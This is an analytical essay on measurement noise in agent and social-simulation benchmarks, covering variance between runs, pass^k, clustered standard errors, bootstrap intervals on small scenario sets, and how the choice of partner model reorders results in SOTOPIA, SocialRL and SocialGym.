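SocialGym (He et al.) measured run noise in its version of *Survivor*, where six players talk, form alliances and vote each other out until a jury picks the winner. It replayed the same deals with the same models in the same seats, and the winner changed in 73% of them. If winners were picked at random, 83% would change, so one game of Survivor is very weak evidence of which model plays best. The ranking from the whole SocialGym tournament is much steadier. A random fifth of the episodes gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical.

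Average scores can stay steady between identical runs even when individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared agents with and without feedback from a simulated user. The user stepped in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in both conditions were identical runs, at temperature 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. If each switch was equally likely to go either way, the typical net change is √113, or about 11 tasks, which moves the overall score by only 1.1 points. Single projects had only about 20 tasks each, so their scores could change more. In a second pair of runs with another model, one project fell from 60% to 25%.

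The same pattern appeared in *SWE-agent* (2024), an early study of coding agents. Over six runs on a set of software repair tasks, the agent solved 17.94% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. But it solved 32.67% of the tasks in at least one run, so the tasks it solved changed a lot from run to run.

Differences between identical runs cancel out only over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A benchmark with a handful of scenarios is closer to this single-task study than to WatchPoint,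 which has 980 tasks.

### Repeated runs and repeated judging in MM-ToolSandBox

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, separated noise in the conversation from noise in the judge's scoring. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios in which a simulated user sends pictures and requests. The tested model must read the pictures and carry out the requests with software tools, and a judge decides whether it succeeded. The researchers ran the entire benchmark three times for two models. They also had the judge score one fixed set of transcripts three times. The table shows the standard deviations of the success rate, in percentage points.

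| | GPT-5.4 | KIMI 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations, newly judged | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Same conversations, judged again | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A complete rerun includes a new judgement, so it should vary more than judging alone. For KIMI 2.6 it varied less, which shows how imprecise a standard deviation estimated from three runs is. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's standard deviation of 1.21 is 0.6 to 7.6. The judge may well contribute much of the variation, but these data are not enough to estimate its share.

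Ma and colleagues report that neither kind of noise changed the models' ranks in the repeated runs. This is weak evidence of a stable ranking, since they repeated runs for only two models, which had tied at 41.5% in the main results. When the judge rescored the fixed transcripts, GPT-5.4 ranged from 41.5% to 43.4% and KIMI 2.6 from 40.4% to 41.9%. These ranges overlap, so pairing the runs differently could have reversed the order.

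If the true standard deviations are close to 1 point, run noise is unlikely to close the 6.6-point gap between these models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next one up. It could easily reverse the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the leader, Claude 4.5 Opus, which is only 0.7 points ahead.

### Do agents take the same steps?

Two runs can take different steps and still reach the same score. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation had to start with the model.

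Yagubyan compared the order in which runs used tools by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. For example, if one run searches the email, looks up the sender and creates the meeting, and another skips the lookup, they differ by one step in three and have a similarity of 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The details that the models passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, at 0.69. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

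Where the order of tools was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was less consistent. This doesn't prove that inconsistency causes mistakes, since a hard task could produce both. Variation in details such as search terms had no clear relation to success, presumably because many different terms find the same email.

When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is consistent with early differences spreading, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged only about three tool calls, so the runs had few later steps in which to diverge. Vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the agreement on details from 0.72 to 0.52. Social scenarios are often just as open-ended, so their episodes may vary at least as much.

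### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. The measure *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), known from the customer service benchmark tau-bench, does. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is:

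pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. It is 0 if c is smaller than k. Suppose that two agents attempt five tasks ten times each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in ten runs | 10 on four tasks, 0 on the fifth | 8 on every task |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
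| pass^2 | 80% | 62% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 47% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 22% |

For agent B, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56 / 120 = 47%. Cubing the success rate would give 51%, but this overestimates pass^3 on average because chance errors in the observed rate raise the cube more than they lower it.

A company might prefer agent A because it can send the fifth kind of request to a person, whereas agent B may fail any customer. The measure can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solved the same 70% of its tasks in every run and always failed the rest would have a lower average success rate than B but a higher pass^3 (70% versus 47%).

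Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, with R2E-Gym and its suggested temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be 0.5%. The agent therefore solves some tasks dependably, but its success on many others depends on luck. Devstral-2 was more consistent, averaging 63.5% with a pass^5 of 49.1% on the simpler scaffold.

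To use pass^k on a scale such as SOTOPIA's goal completion, evaluators must choose a cut-off for success, and the result can depend on whether the cut-off is 7 or 8. In service benchmarks, the simulated user also varies between attempts, so an agent can score a lower pass^k because some of its simulated users were harder to help.

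## How many episodes and scenarios a score needs

More episodes reduce run noise, but a benchmark average also depends on which scenarios its makers wrote. Gong and colleagues tested each model on SOTOPIA-Hard with 70 episodes, five in each of 14 scenarios. Those episodes carry as much information as 14 to 70 independent ones, depending on how similar the scores within each scenario are.

### From independent episodes to grouped ones

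If n independent episodes each have score variance V, their average score has a standard error of √(V / n). The variances of independent scores add, so the sum of the scores has variance n × V. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves V / n, and the standard error is the square root of that.

The variances don't simply add up when episodes share a scenario, because their scores tend to be high or low together. The solution is to split V into the variance between scenarios and the variance within them. With k scenarios and m episodes in each:

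variance of the average = V(between) / k + V(within) / (k × m)

The share of V that lies between scenarios is also the correlation between two episodes of the same scenario, written ρ. With n = k × m episodes in total, the formula becomes:

variance of the average = (V / n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. For SOTOPIA-Hard, the design effect is 1 + 4ρ. If ρ is 0, the 70 episodes are equivalent to 70 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 70 / 3, or about 23. If ρ is 1, the five episodes of a scenario always get the same score, so the 70 episodes are equivalent to only 14.

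Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version that works directly from the scores, without estimating ρ:

(clustered standard error)² = (independent standard error)² + [sum of (score i − average) × (score j − average)] / n²

The sum covers every ordered pair of different episodes in the same scenario. If a model plays three scenarios twice each and scores 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9, its average is 5.5 and the independent standard error is 1.12. The products add up to 34.5, so the clustered standard error is √(1.25 + 34.5 / 36) = 1.49. The correction can be much larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the independent formula. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the independent one.

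The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Gong and colleagues also tested TACT on AgentSense, another benchmark of role-played social situations, with 100 scenario templates and five versions of each. TACT succeeded in 54.2% of the 500 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points. The published interval, 48.0% to 60.2%, accounts for the templates and implies a standard error of 3.1 points. Dividing the second standard error by the first and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.95, so ρ is about 0.24. The other three methods give values of ρ near 0.2.

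Two more studies measured ρ over repeated runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step research and tool use. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The last column below applies each correlation to a design like SOTOPIA-Hard's.

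| Benchmark | ρ | Design effect with 5 episodes | Worth of 70 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSense, goal success | 0.19–0.24 | 1.8–2.0 | 36–40 |
| EVA-Bench, task completion | 0.33–0.47 | 2.3–2.9 | 24–30 |
| GAIA | 0.30–0.77 | 2.2–4.1 | 17–32 |
| Programming problems | 0.74 (median) | 4.0 | 18 |

AgentSense probably has the lowest values because its five versions differ in characters and private information, while the other three benchmarks repeat identical tasks. SOTOPIA's pairings resemble the AgentSense versions, so its 70 hard episodes may be worth 30 or 40 independent ones rather than 14. The spread within scenarios would settle this, but Gong and colleagues don't report it.

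Mustahsan and colleagues give a correct formula for the two kinds of variance, but elsewhere in the paper they recommend a standard error that treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.77 between runs of the same question, that standard error would be about seven times too small for a claim about new questions.

### What TACT's intervals include

Gong and colleagues computed their intervals with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For SOTOPIA-Hard, they drew 14 scenarios at random from the 14 available, allowing repeats. They included all five episodes of each drawn scenario and averaged the scores across the whole sample. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the 95% interval. They used the same procedure for the full benchmark, with 90 scenarios.

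A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of scenarios gives the standard deviation of the scenario averages.

| | All scenarios | SOTOPIA-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 90 | 14 |
| Episodes | 450 | 70 |
| TACT's goal completion | 5.61 | 4.37 |
| 95% interval | 5.13 to 6.09 | 3.00 to 5.80 |
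| Approximate standard error | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of scenario averages | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The standard error is 2.9 times as large on the hard set. The smaller number of scenarios accounts for a factor of √(90 / 14) = 2.5, and the rest comes from the larger spread among the hard scenarios. That larger spread could be chance, but it could also result from the original selection, which favoured tasks with erratic scores.

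The bootstrap keeps the recorded conversations, the judge's ratings, the partner and the trained checkpoint fixed. Its interval still includes run noise, because a conversation that goes unusually well by chance raises its scenario's average, which adds to the spread between scenarios. The interval leaves out anything that would shift many scenarios together, such as a different judge, partner or training run.

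It also doesn't account for how Gong and colleagues chose the checkpoint. They evaluated 96 checkpoints during development and acknowledge that they had no untouched test set. If those scores influenced the choice, the chosen checkpoint probably scored well on these scenarios partly by chance.

Some evaluators redraw the repeated runs as well as the questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), each bootstrap sample draws questions and then draws from the repeated answers to each one. With many questions, this tends to make the interval slightly too wide, because the second draw adds noise that each question's average already contains. Zhou, Wen and colleagues note that redrawing only the questions is enough for claims about new questions, even with one run of each.

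Each of these intervals describes one system's score. When two systems play the same scenarios, an easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both scores together, so overlapping intervals don't show that the systems are equally good.

### New scenarios, new pairings or more runs

Researchers who can afford more episodes can write new scenarios, add character pairings to existing ones or rerun the same pairings. Splitting the variance within scenarios into a part for pairings and a part for run noise shows what each option achieves:

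variance of the average = V(scenario) / scenarios + V(pairing) / (scenarios × pairings) + V(run) / (scenarios × pairings × runs)

"Pairings" means pairings per scenario, and "runs" means runs per pairing. Adding scenarios reduces all three terms, adding pairings reduces the last two, and repeating runs reduces only the last. Gong and colleagues ran each pairing once, so their data can't separate the last two terms. The example below uses invented variances of 4 for scenarios, 3 for pairings and 4 for runs, which reproduce TACT's standard error of 0.24 on the full benchmark.

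| Design | Episodes | Error from scenarios | Error from pairings | Error from run noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 scenarios, 5 pairings, 1 run | 70 | 0.286 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.62 |
| Twice the runs | 140 | 0.286 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.60 |
| Twice the pairings | 140 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.58 |
| Twice the scenarios | 140 | 0.143 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.44 |
| 70 scenarios, 1 pairing, 1 run | 70 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.40 |

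Spreading the original 70 episodes over 70 scenarios lowers the standard error more than any of the three ways of doubling the number of episodes. With 14 scenarios, the standard error would still be 0.53 even with unlimited pairings. Mustahsan and colleagues show the same effect with 400 runs. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

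Repeated runs help most when run noise is a large part of the variance. In the programming study, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and caution that conversations need separate treatment. Episodes are noisier in EVA-Bench, and the same calculation for task completion there shows that the interval could narrow by 31% to 42%.

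Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for more runs. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

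The calculations above treat the scenarios and pairings as sampled. If a claim treats them as fixed, run noise is the only remaining error, and the standard error in the first row falls from 0.62 to √0.057 = 0.24. Treating the 70 episodes as independent gives 0.40, which is too small for the first kind of claim and too large for the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found both errors in real data, where intervals that pooled all runs were typically 2.05 times too narrow for claims about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for claims about the existing ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from sampling problems data variance and the variance between runs on the same problem prediction variance.

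New scenarios help this much only if they are unrelated to the old ones. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models protect people from AI-written scams in live conversations, groups its many scenario variants into 20 families. Its bootstrap resamples whole families because a new variant of the same scam is more like a new pairing than a new scenario.

TACT's results give a rough idea of how many scenarios a score needs. If scenario averages have a standard deviation of 2.3, as on the full benchmark, and each scenario has five pairings, a 95% interval of ±1 point takes about 21 scenarios, ±0.5 about 83, and ±0.25 about 330. Writing and checking that many scenarios may cost far more than running them, in which case some repeated runs are worthwhile.

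### The dispute over small samples

Turning a standard error into an interval requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Miller uses 1.96 standard errors on each side, relying on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is close to normally distributed even if single scores are not. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

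*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many benchmarks are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). For example, if a model passes 20 out of 20 tests, the observed variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 18, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains the success rates reasonably compatible with the observed result, testing each rate with the variance it implies instead of the observed variance. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20 and 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The Bayesian alternative starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible success rates, and updates it with the data.

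To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. On small datasets, intervals from the central limit theorem and the bootstrap contained it much less often than they should have. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as intended at every size.

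A second simulation grouped the questions into 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five. Miller's clustered standard errors and a bootstrap over clusters both gave intervals that were too narrow with few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage for every number of clusters.

The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true rates were drawn from the prior these methods used, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and for independent questions the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small datasets. They report that Bayesian coverage still generally didn't fall below that of the standard method. The simulated clusters were also unusually tight, with settings that imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within a cluster, compared with about 0.2 in AgentSense.

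The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and the three clustered benchmarks in Miller's paper have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. When episodes are grouped by scenario, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of episodes. SOTOPIA's 450 episodes come from only 90 scenarios, and its hard set has 14 scenarios.

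### What a bootstrap over 14 scenarios can do

A set of 14 scenarios falls between the 6 and 20 clusters that Bowyer and colleagues simulated. Their recommended methods don't carry over directly, because goal completion is scored from 0 to 10. Both the Wilson interval and their Bayesian cluster model assume that each episode either succeeds or fails, and the Wilson interval also assumes that episodes are independent.

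Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why percentile intervals like TACT's are too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap slightly underestimates the standard error and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side, but for normally distributed data, a percentile interval misses about 4.8% of the time on each side with 10 observations and 3.6% with 20. By the same calculation, it misses about 4% on each side with 14 scenarios, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 92% of the time.

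Researchers can easily fix this with Hesterberg's correction, which replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with more extreme ones (about the 1.25th and 98.75th for 14 scenarios). They can instead average each scenario's episodes and use the t-distribution, whose multiplier for 14 scenarios is 2.16 instead of 1.96. Using the t-distribution with the slightly larger standard error widens TACT's interval on the hard set from 3.00–5.80 to about 2.8–6.0, but barely changes its interval on all 90 scenarios.

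Skewed scores also make percentile intervals less accurate. Sotopia-RL's interval on the hard set extends 0.86 below its score of 3.00 and 1.07 above it, which suggests a few scenarios with unusually high scores. Hesterberg shows that with skewed data a percentile interval is asymmetric in the right direction but not by enough, so the upper end of 4.07 is probably too low. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, raise a similar concern about medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. They warn that one common way of adapting the bootstrap to these trials is valid only when there are many groups, and that many trials have too few.

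The bootstrap over 14 scenarios is therefore good enough to show that TACT's hard score is uncertain by more than a point in either direction, but not to settle whether a borderline result is significant. Even if the scenario averages are normally distributed, their true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. Using 10,000 resamples makes the calculation repeatable but adds no information about other scenarios. If none of the 14 scenarios includes a quarrel between flatmates, none of the resamples will either. *Beyond Detection* similarly warns that its own intervals describe variation across the 20 families its researchers constructed and guarantee nothing about performance in real use.

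## The choice of partner model

Gong and colleagues tested TACT on 14 hard scenarios, with Qwen3.5-4B as the partner in every conversation. Adding more scenarios with the same partner wouldn't show how TACT does with other partners. In simulations that mix several models, the models behind the other characters shape how an interaction unfolds, as He and colleagues note, citing Roytburg and Ippolito's *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026).

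### Four ways to choose partners

| Arrangement | Whom the tested model meets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | The same model in every episode | How well does each model do with this partner? |
| Self-play | A copy of itself | How well do copies of one model deal with each other? |
| All pairs | Every other tested model in turn | How well does each model do, on average, in this field? |
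| Hidden pool | Partners that developers can't see in advance | How well does each model handle partners nobody tuned it for? |

A fixed partner requires the fewest pairings, because each model added to the comparison adds only one. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* uses GPT-4o as the partner throughout and averages the results over four runs. Because GPT-4o is also one of the tested models, its score comes from self-play, while the other models' scores come from cross-play, in which two different models interact. The main table of Yu and colleagues, where Sotopia-RL narrowly leads GPT-4o, has the same difference.

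Fixed opponents also make benchmarks hard to compare, because a 60% win rate would mean something different against each benchmark's opponents. He et al. list the opponents in earlier tests that use games with secret teams: programmed bots in AvalonBench, GPT-3.5 in LLMArena, GPT-4 in MAgIC, and mostly models from the same family in Werewolf Arena.

Testing all pairs takes more episodes, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but it need not be expensive. The SocialGym tournament of 4,588 episodes cost about $170 in fees for commercial models, plus computing time for the open ones. A model's average result also depends on which other models are included, so adding three weak competitors would raise the win rates of the rest.

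A hidden pool prevents developers from training a model to exploit the test partners. The Melting Pot benchmark (Leibo et al., 2021) similarly requires agents that trained together to play later among unfamiliar agents. With a hidden pool, however, outsiders can't repeat the test or find out which partner caused a low score until the organisers publish the pool.

### Who gets the credit for a shared result

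In one SOTOPIA task, two characters try to find out whether they have a friend in common. GPT-4's character asked, but Llama-2's character didn't answer, even after GPT-4's character pointed this out. Both models failed. A reader of the transcript would blame Llama-2, but the goal scores alone can't show which model was responsible.

Suppose models A and X score 4 out of 10 together on a cooperative task. The next table shows three explanations and the scores each predicts for other pairs.

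| Pair | X is weak | A is weak | A and X don't suit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with X | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B with X | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| A with Y | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| B with Y | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first row is the same in every column, so no number of repeated episodes between A and X would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers have to replace one side while keeping the other. Self-play doesn't do this, because switching from two copies of A to two copies of B changes both sides.

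### The all-pairs test in SOTOPIA

When Zhou and colleagues paired their four models in every combination, weak partners pulled down the scores of strong ones, probably because most of the scenarios require some cooperation. Although Llama-2-70b had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several tests without interaction, it scored lower on all seven dimensions, except when both talked to MPT-30b, the weakest of the four. Zhou and colleagues attribute this exception to MPT's weakness, and it makes sense that social skill matters little if the partner can't follow the conversation.

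A benchmark with MPT as its only partner would therefore have missed the gap between Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. All four models are long out of date, so these results are mainly useful as an early demonstration that the partner can affect a comparison.

### When a new partner reorders the methods

Yu and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA-Hard with five partner models, always with GPT-4o as the judge. Goal-RL is a simpler version of Sotopia-RL that learns only from progress towards the goal.

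| Partner | Sotopia-RL | Goal-RL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned Qwen2.5-7B | 7.75 | 7.21 | 6.76 |
| GPT-4o | 7.39 | 6.57 | 5.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.71 | 6.61 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 6.38 | 5.57 | 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.64 | 6.80 | 6.88 |

Sotopia-RL comes first with every partner, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that it didn't just learn to exploit one of them. But its lead over behaviour cloning is 1.48 points with GPT-4o and only 0.17 with Claude. The lead with Claude is smaller than the 0.22 difference between Sotopia-RL's scores with GPT-4o in two tables of the paper. Goal-RL and behaviour cloning swap places when the partners are DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen2.5-72B. With Claude as partner, Sotopia-RL has the lowest average of the three across all seven dimensions (3.24, against 3.43 for Goal-RL and 3.35 for behaviour cloning).

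The SocialRL paper by Wang and colleagues compared more methods and repeated each pairing five times, so we can check whether such reversals exceed the variation between runs. It tested the original Qwen2.5-7B and five trained versions. SDPO learns from better and worse segments of conversations, ArCHer learns from the outcomes of whole conversations, and SocialRL, the paper's own method, combines outcomes with a score for every turn. The table shows goal completion on SOTOPIA-Hard, with the standard deviation between repetitions.

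| Method | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B | Partner: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialRL | 6.34 ± 0.30 | 6.06 ± 0.23 | 6.03 ± 0.35 | 5.54 ± 0.24 |
| Sotopia-RL | 6.92 ± 0.51 | 4.68 ± 0.32 | 4.43 ± 0.28 | 4.34 ± 0.33 |
| ArCHer | 4.71 ± 0.42 | 4.74 ± 0.43 | 4.43 ± 0.33 | 4.95 ± 0.25 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.17 ± 0.32 | 3.94 ± 0.44 | 4.49 ± 0.28 | 5.11 ± 0.37 |
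| No extra training | 5.38 ± 0.45 | 4.03 ± 0.23 | 4.58 ± 0.17 | 4.18 ± 0.37 |
| SDPO | 5.85 ± 0.22 | 3.60 ± 0.28 | 3.75 ± 0.18 | 4.22 ± 0.37 |

The order changes in every column. Sotopia-RL is first with Qwen2.5-7B and fourth with GPT-5.5, while ArCHer rises from last to third and behaviour cloning from fifth to second.

Run-to-run noise can't explain the larger reversals. Sotopia-RL leads behaviour cloning by 1.75 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner and trails it by 0.77 with GPT-5.5. With five repetitions of each method, the standard error of a difference is √[(SD₁² + SD₂²) / 5], or 0.27 for the first gap and 0.22 for the second, so both gaps exceed three standard errors. Sotopia-RL's lead over SocialRL in the first column is less certain, at 0.58 points with a standard error of 0.26.

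These errors measure only the variation across repeated runs of the same 14 scenarios, but the pattern also appears on other scenarios. With Qwen2.5-7B as partner, Sotopia-RL beats SocialRL on the full SOTOPIA benchmark (7.19 to 6.64) and on AgentSense (63.5% to 61.0%). With each of the other three partners, SocialRL wins on both. On the 259-scenario SOTOPIA-π test set, however, SocialRL leads with all four partners, and only the lower ranks change with the partner.

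Wang and colleagues also write that they trained their policies against the four models that serve as test partners. If the competing methods weren't trained against the same models, some of SocialRL's advantage may come from this difference in training. Testing every method with a hidden pool of partner models would rule this out.

The partner matters even when the tested models are far apart in ability. On SOTOPIA-Hard, with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, GPT-5.5 scored 8.49 and the small Gemma-3-4B, without extra training, scored 5.14. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, GPT-5.5 scored 6.95 and Gemma scored 7.05, so GPT-5.5's lead of more than three points disappeared. GPT-5.5 may make more concessions to a weak partner than to a copy of itself, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

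### Why self-play can't rank competitors

SocialGym's version of Werewolf has six players. Two are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. One model plays the whole werewolf team and another the whole village. He and colleagues left self-play out of the tournament but ran it separately, with these win rates for GPT-5-mini:

| GPT-5-mini's team | Against other models | Against itself |
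|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 89% | 37% |
| Villagers | 96% | 63% |

The tournament schedule implies that GPT-5-mini played 27 games as the werewolves, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 72% to 96%. The self-play figure comes from 60 games, with an interval of about 26% to 49%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5-mini is good at both roles, but in self-play it also faces a good opponent. Every game has one winning team, so the self-play column must add up to 100%. When both roles count equally, any model therefore wins half of its self-play games, regardless of skill.

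Win rates for a single role in self-play don't rank the models either. Gemma3-12B's werewolves won 90% of their self-play games, far more than GPT-5-mini's, but they faced weaker villagers. In the tournament, Gemma3-12B's villagers cast 59% of their votes against a werewolf, compared with 77% for GPT-5-mini's and only 16% for those of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B's werewolves still won just 58% of their self-play games, perhaps because they also played badly. In the tournament, they cast 36% of their votes against their own partner.

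Self-play shows whether a model is better at deceiving or at detecting deception, though the result also reflects any advantage the rules give one side. It is also the relevant test for a company that plans to have copies of one model negotiate with each other.

### Why SocialGym's ratings hardly depend on the opponents

He and colleagues found that their ranking from competitive games mostly didn't depend heavily on the opponents, although the drop from 89% to 37% might suggest otherwise. They rate models on the Elo scale, known from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. They recalculated each model's rating from its results against only the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models, keeping the opponents' ratings fixed. On average, the ratings moved by 8 points. The full ratings run from 922 to 1122, so a change of 8 could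 swap close neighbours, such as Gemma3-4B at 955 and Qwen3-4B at 953, but not reorder the whole table.

He and colleagues also compared actual and predicted win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents. The two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. One of the larger gaps was for Gemma3-4B, which won 51% of its comparisons with weaker models when its rating predicted 55%.

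This is compatible with the self-play gap because a rating accounts for the opponent's strength and a win rate doesn't. Under Elo, a strong model should win often against weak opponents and half the time against itself, and GPT-5-mini's 37% and 63% average 50%. Much of the drop therefore comes from the harder opponent.

However, the check pools 18 games and both roles, so a model that does unusually well against some opponents in one game and unusually badly in another can still have a steady overall rating. It also groups the opponents, which can hide a bad match-up with one of them. And no single scale can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

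The ranking in the SocialRL results is more sensitive to the choice of partner than the ranking in SocialGym, probably in part because the methods' scores are closer together. Averaged over the four partners on SOTOPIA-Hard, the five methods ranked below SocialRL are within 0.74 points of each other, so a method that does moderately better with one partner can change the order. SocialGym compares ten models ranging from 1.7 billion parameters up to GPT-5-mini, and differences that large are harder to reverse by changing the partner.

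### Cooperation with strangers

SocialGym's check covers only competitive games, but the choice of partner may matter more in cooperative ones. Researchers studied this in game-playing agents before language models were common. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, for a shared score of up to 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), agents scored about 24 with copies of themselves but averaged below 3 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same training method.

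The agents had developed private conventions. A hint about a red card might mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "throw away your oldest" in another. Either convention works well if the partner shares it, so self-play scores can't show whether an agent cooperates well in general or has only learned an arbitrary code.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves worked well together but did much worse with people, whose habits differed from their own (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*). Language models share ordinary language, which probably makes such complete breakdowns rarer. They can still differ in how they take turns, signal agreement or divide work.

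Cross-play only reveals cooperation if the score measures it. For its four cooperation and coordination games, SocialGym reports how often a model scored higher than another player in the same episode, and a tie doesn't count as a win. In the stag hunt, GPT-5-mini has a rate of 67.9% and Gemma3-4B has 0%. But if all four hunters catch the stag and receive the same reward, every player's rate for that episode is 0%. A model could therefore get 0% by cooperating perfectly, or a high rate by catching a hare while the others fail to catch the stag. He and colleagues acknowledge that these rates describe relative outcomes, not how often the group succeeded. To measure cooperation, they would need to compare the group's total score between line-ups that differ in only one player.

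### Roles and speaking order

How two models compare can also depend on which role they play. In SocialGym's Resistance, a team sends players on missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. Of the ten models, GPT-5-mini has the highest rating on the Resistance side (1296) and Qwen2.5-3B has the lowest (603), but both rank near the middle as spies (1076 and 1050). A benchmark that tested models only as spies would therefore show almost no difference between these two.

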